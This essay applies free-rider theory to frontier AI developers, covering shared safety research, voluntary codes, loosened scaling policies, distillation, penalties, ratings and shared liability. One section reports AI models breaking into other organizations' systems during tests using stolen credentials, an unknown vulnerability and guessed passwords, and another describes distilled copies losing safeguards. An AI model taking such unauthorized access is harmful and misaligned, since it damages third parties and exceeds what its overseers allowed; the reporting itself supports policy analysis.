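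| Conduct | Joint effort? | Benefit taken? | Able to contribute? | Exploitive intent? | Property or promise breached? | Free riding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm uses published safety methods and publishes none | Loose | Yes | Yes | Depends on its reasons | No | Yes, if it contributes in no other way and has no good reason |
| Small firm does the same | Loose | Yes | Hardly | Probably not | No | No |
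| Firm declines a voluntary code | Among those who follow it | Yes, unavoidably | Yes | Unclear | No | Only if it also skips the work |
| Firm loosens safeguards because rivals have none | Only if enough others keep theirs | Only if enough others keep theirs | Usually | Depends on what rivals have done | Perhaps a promise | Not if most rivals really have stopped |
| Firm skips safeguards and endangers others | Not always | Not always | Yes | Not always | Not necessarily | Only if others are taking precautions |
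| Firm distils a rival's model against its terms | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the accusations are true | A promise, and perhaps property | Only in the loose sense |

### Using published safety methods and publishing none

Researchers who publish a safety method have not usually agreed with anyone to share the work. Someone who posts a bread recipe online can't complain that a baker uses it and never posts one in return. But some safety research is expensive, and companies fund it partly to reduce a danger that threatens all of them, which makes it more like cleaning up a lake that fishermen share than posting a recipe.

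The company that uses the method also accepts the benefit in Simmons's sense, because it has to choose the method, assign staff to it and build it into a model. So the usual objection, that people don't owe anything for benefits they didn't ask for, doesn't help the company much.

A demand fails Cullity's test if having to honour every demand of the same sort would leave practically everyone worse off. A rule that everyone who uses a published method must publish one of equal value would probably fail, because it would stop small companies from using the methods. A rule that each user should contribute in proportion to its means seems much more likely to pass.

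The safety result costs 10 units and is worth 6 to each of four firms, so an equal share is 2.5. If one firm is a start-up that can spare only 1 unit and pays it, the other three can cover the rest by paying 3 each, and each still gains 3. The start-up has paid the least, but it has paid all it could, so it is no more a free rider than the villager with the broken leg. A large firm that pays 1 unit when it could easily pay 3 is free riding on part of its share.

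A graded judgment therefore has to be based on how much a company gives relative to what it could give. If only units or papers counted, the start-up and the stingy large firm would be judged the same. But relative to capacity, a start-up that could spare 1 unit and gives nothing still commits a minor wrong.

Counting papers can also miss other contributions. A company may report accidents, pass on warnings about attackers or let a rival test its models. A company that carefully applies other people's methods also makes its own models less dangerous, which lowers the risk for everyone. It can free ride on research while still contributing to safety.

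Companies can dispute the free-rider label in two ways. First, they can deny that there is a joint effort. Mark Zuckerberg's view that each company should take responsibility for its own products amounts to this. The denial is weaker if the company's own products depend on methods that its rivals paid for. Second, they can say that publication would help attackers. That is a legitimate reason to withhold some results, and a company that acts on it lacks exploitive intent. But it can still send the details privately to other developers, so a company that neither publishes nor shares them privately needs a further excuse.

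### Declining a voluntary code

The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security explains what the Act requires on the most serious risks (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

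A company contributes by testing its models, securing them and reporting accidents, all of which it could do without signing the code. It could also sign and do very little. The Act applies to companies whether or not they sign, so it still covers Meta, which declined.

Whether Meta was free riding therefore depends on what it did after declining to sign the code. If signatories make their models safer, Meta benefits from greater trust in AI and a lower risk of disaster, and it can't refuse these benefits. If it matched the signatories' precautions in its own way, it did its share. If it did much less, it was free riding, unless it did less because it objected to the code and had good grounds for objecting.

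Cullity makes an exception for legitimate moral objections, but an objection to legal uncertainty is mainly about cost. It could justify refusing the terms, though it would not justify doing less safety work than the signatories do.

Observers may not draw these distinctions. Delton and colleagues found that people condemn those who merely opt out of a joint effort, so a company that declines to sign a code can expect some criticism even if it does everything the code requires. That criticism would be weak evidence that the company is free riding.

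A graded judgment would consider which measures a company omits and how much each one matters. xAI, for instance, signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Judged on safety work alone, that is close to signing everything. Meta later signed the White House accord, which is also voluntary, so it does not seem to object to joint commitments as such.

### Loosening safeguards because rivals have none

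In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models. The company wrote that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would do so only if it first confirmed that the risks had really changed, announced the adjustment publicly, checked that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision on adjusting requirements drew criticism. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company will continue to use and develop the Preparedness Framework.

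Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had implied that the company would stop developing and releasing models if it couldn't keep the risks acceptably low. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In it, Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem" and argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told TIME, in a remark that Semafor repeated, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

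Rivals were one of several reasons Anthropic (2026) gave in its announcement. It also said that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that some of the protections it might need were beyond any single company. It cited a report by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, which describes the highest of its security levels as "currently not possible".

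#### Is a company that copies its rivals a free rider?

Delton and colleagues don't count conditional cooperators, who contribute as long as enough others do, as free riders. The Nottingham students mildly approved of refusing to contribute when the other player had also refused. If OpenAI's rivals really had abandoned their safeguards, OpenAI would have little to free ride on.

But OpenAI's clause refers to "another" developer, so a single company dropping its safeguards could trigger it even if most others keep theirs. Suppose six developers have safeguards and one drops them. If a second does the same, it still benefits from the precautions of the other four, so it is free riding on them. Each of the four could then cite the first defector in turn, until nobody had safeguards. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective would slow this down but might not stop it, since each company could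 keep its safeguards only slightly stronger than those of the company below it.

When all of a firm's rivals have stopped safety testing, skipping its own tests may no longer be unfair to them, but it still endangers the public. In the example of the skipped safety test, each time a firm skips a test, its three rivals lose 6 units between them and the public loses 2. Rivals who have skipped their own tests are in a poor position to complain about their loss, but the public has skipped nothing.

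Anthropic's case is different because the company had not yet reduced its contribution. A company that still contributes its share isn't free riding, whatever it says it may do later. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and Williams and Freund, of the research organization GovAI, confirm that it kept its existing protections.

The change still matters because it could affect whether companies cooperate. Under the old policy, as Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic started from a high level of protection and could lower it if rivals did not match it. Under the new one, it starts lower and goes higher only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Both policies are forms of conditional cooperation, but companies that all follow the first can start a joint effort, while those that all follow the second may wait for someone else to move.

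Anthropic's policy has three commitments that depend on rivals:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead in building a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary.
- If one competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

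The second commitment lapses if even one competitor at that level lacks a strong argument. If most developers are careful and one isn't, Anthropic has no commitment in this list to delay unless it is in the lead. However, the company says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

#### The complaint about promises

Much of the criticism concerns a broken promise, which is a different wrong from free riding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He still credited Anthropic for its honesty, because he thinks openly abandoning a commitment shows more integrity than silently breaking it later.

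How much Anthropic had promised is disputed. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. In the first version, the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened it to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. But Williams and Freund also think Anthropic failed to correct people who believed the pledge was binding. Someone who took a job at the company because of the pledge would have a complaint even if the company never free rode on anyone.

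They came to view the change more positively as they studied it, partly because a company that kept the escape clause would be tempted to argue that its own addition to the risk was small. They think that whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. Their main worry about other companies is that those companies will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

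In November 2026, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Ahead of Anthropic's stock market flotation, the Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined them. Unlike a charge of free riding, this charge of hypocrisy would stand even if every other developer were equally careless.

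Less than two weeks later, Anthropic slowed its own work for safety reasons, as OpenAI had done in September when it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported on 30 November that the company would delay training its newest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, called for an industry slowdown and more regulation but rejected a complete halt.

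In 2023, after thousands of researchers and executives asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for six months, Juvshik argued that if some companies paused voluntarily, the others would get a free ride, because they would eventually share the benefits of safer development. That would clearly be true if most developers slowed down together and one carried on. When a company slows down by itself, it is harder to identify a joint effort that the others are failing to join. Rivals may also gain customers from Anthropic's delay, but they would benefit from its absence, not its safety work.

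A graded judgment is most useful in this case because conduct varies so much. Observers could consider how many rivals had dropped their safeguards first, how far the company lowered its own, and whether it admitted doing so. A company that relaxes one rule after five competitors have abandoned it, and says so, is far less blameworthy than one that uses a single rival as a pretext for doing the same. A developer also can't be blamed for missing RAND's highest security level if nobody can reach it. The next level down, which Anthropic now lists as an industry-wide recommendation, is not obviously impossible.

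### Skipping safeguards and endangering others

Four developers disclosed between July and September 2026 that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. According to KTVU's list, OpenAI's model used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organizations. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" that gave its model internet access during a cybersecurity test. Google's Gemini got into three companies during a test, by guessing passwords in one case and finding credentials in a public repository in the other two. Google disclosed this about four months later, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

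These incidents are examples of a shared hazard, but they don't show that any developer deliberately skipped a safeguard. The victims had not failed to pay for anything, and they may not have joined any safety agreement. Their complaint is that someone broke into their computers, and it would be just as strong if no other developer had ever taken a precaution.

Skipping safety precautions is free riding only insofar as the developer relies on its rivals' precautions. Trout uses the term more widely, which makes the wrong sound like a failure to contribute a fair share. A developer could pay its full share into a common fund for safety research, publish every result, and still skip a test that would have shown its model to be dangerous. It would not be free riding on research, yet it might do more damage than a company that contributed nothing.

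Severity is easier to grade here than in the other cases because expected harm can be put on a scale. Skipping a test that would remove a 5% chance of an accident causes five times the expected harm of skipping one that would remove a 1% chance of the same accident. Nobody knows the percentages this precisely, but observers can also consider what the developer knew, whether it had seen similar failures before, and how soon it told the victims.

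If the 2016 finding about negligence applies to AI companies, the public will probably judge careless developers severely. But in Jago and Pfeffer's pesticide experiment, people became much more lenient when they learned that a supplier was at fault. A developer that blames an outside testing firm might also be judged more leniently, whether or not it deserves to be.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers often distill their own models to make a small model that imitates a large one. The dispute is about companies that distill a rival's model without permission.

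In a February 2026 memo to a US House committee, OpenAI described the Chinese developer DeepSeek's use of distillation as part of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on capabilities that OpenAI and other American laboratories had developed. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Taipei Times, OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party services that masked where the requests came from.

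Two months later, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told the same committee that this was stealing. Mahmood (2026) described the method in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*. A company opens fraudulent accounts, sends a rival's model huge numbers of questions, and trains its own model on the answers. He cited Anthropic's report that such campaigns had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Chinese developer MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them.

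#### What the accused say

DeepSeek has denied part of the accusation. When its paper on the R1 model was under review at the journal *Nature* in 2025, its researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the underlying model had been trained on web pages, some of which contained text that OpenAI's models had generated. This text could explain why an earlier DeepSeek model sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, which Mahmood presents as a sign of large-scale distillation. But the denial came before the memo, so it doesn't cover OpenAI's later claims about disguised access.

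Some Chinese observers also object to how Washington has framed the issue. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Centre of International Security and Strategy, wrote that beliefs about how China acquires AI now shape American policy, "whether fully substantiated or not". ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes her in its report on an April 2026 White House memo that made similar accusations.

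Mahmood's argument from the gap between Chinese and American models is weak. He points out that the best Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind the best American ones, and says independent research would be unlikely to produce such a steady gap. But Chinese companies can also read published research, and a steady shortage of advanced chips could keep the gap steady. Mahmood concedes that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

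#### Free riding, theft or a broken promise

OpenAI's use of the term "free riding" fits economists' loose sense, which covers anyone who benefits without paying, but not the stricter definition. OpenAI's models are commercial products that its own investors paid for, and it sells access to them. DeepSeek did not owe it a share of the development costs, any more than a restaurant owes a competitor a share of the cost of inventing a dish. The distillers may even have paid the normal price for their questions.

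The accused developers seem to have broken a promise. Customers accept terms of service that forbid using a model's answers to train competing models, and someone who opens thousands of accounts under false names intends to evade those terms. If the accusations are true, the wrong is breach of contract and deception. The public may not take the breach of contract very seriously, because research by Uriel Haran, which Jago and Pfeffer cite, found that people regard a contract signed by an organization as less like a moral promise than one signed by an individual.

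Whether distillation is also theft depends on what the law lets a developer own. It could be theft even though OpenAI still has its model afterwards. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets, although Google still had the documents he took. But those documents were secret, whereas a model's answers go to anyone who asks, so a developer's claim to own the answers, or the abilities they reveal, is less straightforward.

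The American developers also trained their own models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, and authors and newspapers have sued several of them for doing so without permission. This makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that learning from somebody else's output without paying for it is always wrong, though it doesn't excuse DeepSeek's conduct.

A graded judgment would distinguish the cases better than a single label. Mahmood estimates that DeepSeek's first effort probably used a few accounts and a few thousand examples, a tiny fraction of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported. Developers also permit some distillation, and many people who buy resold accounts in China probably just want to use the chatbot. The island students saw little difference in how much punishment a "free rider" and a "thief" deserved, which suggests that the choice between the two labels may matter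 less to the public than to lawyers.

#### Safeguards lost in copying

OpenAI told Congress that when companies copy a model's capabilities through distillation, the copy often lacks the original's safeguards, which makes misuse in areas such as biology and chemistry easier. The White House memo went further, claiming that distillation lets foreign companies deliberately remove security measures.

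There is good reason to expect copies to lose some safeguards, because many safeguards are not part of the model. Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological weapons, for example, include separate classifiers that screen conversations, limits on who may bypass them, and staff who look for new ways around them. Training on the model's answers copies none of these. A company that collects only answers about programming or mathematics will also get few examples of the model refusing a dangerous request. The copier can avoid the loss by adding its own safeguards. Because OpenAI competes with the companies it accuses, there is reason to want measurements of how unsafe the copies are before accepting the claim that safeguards are often lost.

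If the claim is true, distillers are not free riding on OpenAI's safety work, because they leave that work behind. They take the capabilities and may create a new hazard by releasing them without protection. That wrong would resemble skipping a safety test, and it would be just as serious if a company had developed the same unprotected model by itself.

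## Excluding free riders or penalising them in proportion

Two people can agree that a developer is free riding and still disagree about how to respond. Someone who sees free riders as a distinct category will want to shut the developer out or warn others about it, while someone who sees free riding as a graded wrong will ask how much the developer is holding back and want a penalty to match. A rule can also combine the two responses, as when speeding fines rise with speed but a driver who goes fast enough loses their licence.

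### Punishment that grows with the shortfall

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put 112 students into groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 tokens, and each token put into a joint project returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, the same return as in the example of the four firms. The students played ten rounds this way and another ten in which they could also see what each of the others had contributed and pay to punish them. One punishment point cost a token and took away 10% of the recipient's earnings for that round.

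Many students bought points, which someone who cared only about money would never have done, and they gave more points to people who had contributed less. In groups that stayed together, students who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received a mean of 6.8 points, which took away about two thirds of their earnings. Students within two tokens of the average received far fewer.

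Punishment this heavy makes free riding unprofitable. Someone who keeps all 20 tokens while the other three contribute everything earns 44, but 6.8 punishment points reduce that to 14, which is less than the 32 they would have earned by contributing everything.

Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2001), in *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism*, repeated the game with students in the United States and France. They added a version in which points were free to give and did not reduce the recipient's earnings, but only showed how strongly others disapproved. Students gave more points of both types to people whose contributions were further below the group's average or the giver's own.

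| Experiment | Effect of a point | Average contribution without points | Average contribution with points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Gächter, new groups each round | Cuts earnings | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Fehr and Gächter, same group throughout | Cuts earnings | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Masclet and colleagues, same group throughout | Cuts earnings | 6.0 | 11.1 |
| Masclet and colleagues, same group throughout | Shows disapproval | 6.6 | 9.0 |

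Disapproval alone raised contributions about half as much as punishment that cut earnings, and the effect did not last as long. Mild disapproval seems to have done little. Students who received more than 15 of 30 possible disapproval points tended to contribute more in the next round, while those who received fewer tended to contribute less. However, those who received the most points had usually contributed the least, so they had the most room to increase their contributions. When Masclet and colleagues formed new groups each round, disapproval had no lasting effect.

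Over the first five rounds, students who could punish others by cutting their earnings earned less than those who could only express disapproval (22.8 tokens a round against 25.6). Over the next five they earned more (26.0 against 24.4), because they contributed more and punished less. Some low contributors also punished people who had contributed more than they had. Masclet and colleagues attribute this to spite, since it disappeared when points could not reduce anyone's earnings. Rivals who can fine one another might similarly use fines against a careful competitor.

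These experiments don't show that graded penalties work better than exclusion, because nobody could leave a group or throw anyone out.

### Exclusion as the last step

Fehr and Gächter cite the British miners' strike of 1984 as a case of exclusion. People in the mining villages boycotted shops and cinemas to isolate those who went on working, expelled them from football teams and choirs, and made them sing alone in chapel. The strikers called them "scabs". The villagers treated a man according to which side he was on and made no allowance for how long he had held out before going back to work.

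Other communities reach exclusion gradually. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared field studies of people who had shared pastures, forests and irrigation channels for generations. She reported that the arrangements that lasted usually had small penalties for a first offence and larger ones for serious or repeated offences. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone breaking the rules of the commons might ask for a little money or sake, but the village could bar a persistent offender altogether.

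Ostrom thought that small penalties are often enough because people tend to break a rule under temporary pressure, and a small fine reminds them that others have noticed. A heavy fine on someone in trouble may only cause resentment. But we can't tell from her evidence how much graduated penalties helped these communities survive, since a stable community may find it easier to be lenient.

### What a mistaken label costs

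A group that labels people can overlook a free rider or mistake a cooperator for one. Delton and colleagues argue that the second mistake is usually worse. The others lose something at first when they overlook a free rider, but he will probably shirk again and reveal himself. A cooperator whom the others wrongly shun is likely to withdraw in return, and both sides miss out on what they could have gained by working together.

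Delton and colleagues cite simulations in which natural selection favoured agents who avoided false accusations, even though this meant tolerating many cheats. Those simulations modelled exchanges between pairs. In a larger group, the remaining members can carry on without the person they have wrongly excluded, so the mistake may harm them less.

Suppose that a group loses 3 once if it overlooks a free rider, and that wrongly labelling a cooperator forfeits gains of 2 a round for 10 rounds, or 20 in total. If *p* is the probability that a suspect is a free rider, labelling the suspect avoids an average loss of 3*p* and forfeits an average gain of 20(1 − *p*). Labelling is worthwhile only if 3*p* is greater than 20(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above 20/23, or about 0.87. Someone who is 80% sure should therefore keep cooperating and watch what happens next.

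The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Cost of overlooking a free rider | Cost of wrongly accusing a cooperator | The response pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 3, once | 2 a round for 10 rounds | 0.87 |
| 3, once | 2, because the group suspends the suspect for only one round | 0.40 |
| 3 a round for 10 rounds, because nobody finds out | 2 a round for 10 rounds | 0.40 |
| 1,000, once | 2 a round for 10 rounds | 0.02 |

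The one-round suspension needs much weaker evidence than the permanent label, as long as the group uses the round to find out the truth and the suspect comes back without a grudge. This is a reason to start with small penalties. The difference between penalties also resolves an apparent conflict between two papers by the Santa Barbara group. The paper on opting out treats condemning a harmless person as a minor mistake, while the paper on free rider categories treats a false accusation as a serious one. Both can be right, because people lose little by disapproving of someone but can lose a lot by refusing to work with them.

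The last row covers the case where one miss could be catastrophic. With a potential loss of 1,000, it would be worth excluding 49 innocent members to stop one dangerous one. Delton and colleagues' argument relies on the group surviving its mistake and correcting it later, which may not be possible after a catastrophe.

That calculation assumes that exclusion prevents the catastrophe. A developer expelled from an industry body can keep building models, perhaps with less help in making them safe. If exclusion prevented only a tenth of the expected loss, it would be worthwhile only when *p* was above 0.17. The prospect of catastrophe is therefore a stronger argument for measures that physically stop a dangerous release than for labelling developers as free riders, and it concerns the hazard of the release rather than free riding.

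### Yes-or-no instruments for developers

#### Membership of an industry body

Developers can require minimum safety practices for membership of an industry body. This is most useful when the body provides something it can withhold, such as the threat reports that members of the Frontier Model Forum share.

The main objection to exclusion is that it makes the excluded company more dangerous to everyone else. If its rivals learn of a new way to steal models and don't warn it, thieves will target that company. A membership body could avoid this by sending urgent warnings to all developers and reserving other benefits, such as votes or a public seal of approval, for members that meet its conditions.

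Competition law is another obstacle, because a club of leading companies that sets conditions for its rivals can look like a cartel. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI publicly supported him. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* noted that it was unclear whether antitrust enforcers would let companies coordinate their pace.

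#### Approval before release

Under an approval system, a developer could not release a powerful model until an outside body had tested it. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported that the chief executives of both companies wanted independent testing before release. Unlike punishment, approval acts before the harm happens and applies to every developer, so nobody has to decide beforehand which company is the free rider. It also limits the damage from a false alarm, because a developer that wrongly fails can fix the problem or appeal, and loses some weeks or months of sales.

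David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, objects to the delay. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a sympathetic account on a partisan site, quotes him calling the idea a "DMV for AI", after the American motor vehicle offices known for their queues. Sacks points out that American regulators take years to approve new drugs and aircraft, and predicts that China would win the race in the meantime. He also expects regulatory capture, with the largest companies shaping the rules to keep smaller ones out.

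The comparison with drugs is imperfect, because drug trials have to follow patients over time, whereas evaluators can run many tests on a model at once. But if there are few competent evaluators, a queue would delay careful developers as well as careless ones. The worry about capture applies to any rule that incumbents help to write. Analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that the companies seemed to be trying to set the terms of their own oversight.

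According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department used an export-control directive to order the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on national security grounds, within days of its release in June 2026. With a standing approval process, Anthropic would at least have known in advance what it had to show.

Congress has not passed a law that requires approval, and President Trump has dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "hoax". Anthropic has offered lawmakers its own draft, which leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the response of Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs. Cimino wrote that Anthropic had turned its published proposals into legislative language because policymakers wanted to see it, and had shared the text with a few congressional offices.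 He said the draft left out Amodei's ideas about slowing down because the company was still working out whether they could become law. Mowshowitz replied that circulating a bill shows what a company is asking for, and that he would reject this one even as a compromise.

#### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported at least 80 prominent signatories that day and said Anthropic had not immediately responded to a request for comment. The organizers later reported more than 1,000 signatories in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

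*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists three charges the organizers made against Anthropic. They said that it warns about self-improving AI systems but presents its progress towards them to investors as an advantage, that it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. According to the Center for AI Safety, these included bills in California and New York. An Anthropic spokesperson had told the Associated Press in September that the company had been calling for regulation for several years.

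The case for such a label is that it is simple and hard to ignore. People who want AI to advance as fast as possible signed the statement alongside people who want to stop it, and they could hardly have agreed on a detailed scorecard. The Center for AI Safety also argues that AI safety organizations are reluctant to criticise Anthropic because so much of their funding comes from its leaders, so a blunt public statement may bring out criticism that people would otherwise withhold.

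The main objection is that the company has no way to lose the label. The signatories did not specify what Anthropic would have to do to count as safe, and a partial improvement would leave the label in place. They also singled out one company because they think it trades on a reputation for safety. A developer that does less and promises nothing avoids the criticism, which could discourage companies from making promises.

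We can't tell whether the label affected investors. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest IPO on record, but the press was already reporting a price of $83 a share on the day the signatories published their statement, so the statement may have come too late to matter.

### Graded instruments for developers

#### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index, cited earlier for its grades on information sharing, covers 37 indicators in six areas. Reviewers grade each company in the areas they know best, weighting the indicators as they see fit, and the institute averages their grades. In July 2026, Anthropic ranked first of the nine companies with 2.66, or C+, on a scale where an A is 4.0, and the French developer Mistral ranked last with 0.33.

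Two people connected with the index signed the November statement. Max Tegmark founded and chairs the institute, and David Krueger was one of the seven reviewers. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so we don't know how Krueger graded Anthropic. Signing the statement may have been consistent with the index, because Anthropic can be the safest of nine developers and still be unsafe. The reviewers gave no company more than a D+ for its preparations against catastrophic loss of control. A scale lets us compare developers, but someone still has to decide what score is good enough.

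The case for a rating is that it can reward partial progress. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between two editions, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The institute also gives each company specific advice, such as telling OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's internal safety advisers.

A low grade costs a company nothing by itself, so it resembles Masclet and colleagues' disapproval points. Those points raised contributions for a while, among people who met repeatedly, and mostly when the disapproval was strong. The index would probably have a more lasting effect if customers, insurers or investors used it to decide whom to deal with.

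The main objection is that the grades partly measure how much companies disclose. The institute concedes that it can't check companies' claims independently, and that it is hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that shares little. Four of the nine companies did not answer its questionnaire.

Mistral publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that customers can adapt the models and add their own controls. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports a different complaint from Mistral, that the index penalises this approach. That may be a fair criticism of the grades for built-in safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the full safety framework that the institute recommended.

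The institute also applies the same absolute standards to companies of every size. This makes sense for measuring danger, but identifying free riders also requires knowing how much each company is able to contribute.

#### Fines under state law

The index's reviewers also received summaries of three state laws that are in force or due to take effect: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The first two require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. SB 53's fines rise with the severity of the violation, up to $1 million. The version of the RAISE Act that New York agreed on in December 2025 allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

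These fines are graduated sanctions of the kind Ostrom described, but even the largest is too small to change a leading developer's calculations. It is $3 million, about 0.004% of what Anthropic raised in November, whereas the heaviest punishment in Fehr and Gächter's experiment took two thirds of a free rider's earnings. Bad publicity or a court order might have more effect.

#### Shared residual liability

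A catastrophe could cost more than the company that caused it can pay. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, and it has too little reason to be careful because its victims would bear the rest of the loss. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the other leading developers should cover the excess. Insurers in American states have a similar arrangement, in which the rest of the industry pays a failed member's claims.

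Riskier developers would pay larger shares. Suppose a catastrophe costs 100 and the responsible firm can pay 40. Three other firms divide the remaining 60 in proportion to their risk scores of 3, 2 and 1, so they pay 30, 20 and 10. If the riskiest of the three had lowered its score to 2, it would have paid 24, and the others would have paid 24 and 12.

This gives developers a financial reason to prevent accidents at other companies. If a rival has a 1% chance of causing this catastrophe, the firm that would owe 30 expects to lose 0.3, so it gains by spending anything less than that to remove the danger. Friedman expects firms to share safety tools, inspect one another and set up joint insurance, with basic cover for members that meet minimum standards and further cover for those that do more. This would combine a condition of entry with graded benefits. He suggests that the law include an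 antitrust exemption to allow such cooperation.

The obvious objection is moral hazard, since a careless firm might take more risks if it knew that its rivals would cover part of the damage. Friedman's main answer is that rivals should pay nothing until the responsible firm has run out of money. He admits that this could bankrupt a company close to an important safety breakthrough, or let a less scrupulous competitor buy its assets. The law could instead set a lower threshold and treat rivals' payments as loans that the responsible firm must repay. He also points out that the public already bears the cost of moral hazard, and that rivals are better placed than the public to do something about it.

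The risk scores are a harder problem because Friedman suggests calculating them from computing power, model size and AI revenue, which measure a company's size more than its care. A large developer with excellent safeguards would owe more than a small reckless one, and could lower its share mainly by getting smaller. Including safety test results would improve the formula, but regulators would then have to judge each company's safety, a task Friedman hoped to leave to the firms. The scheme also takes effect only after a court finds a developer liable, and he concedes that if courts rarely do so, its rivals will have little reason to monitor it.
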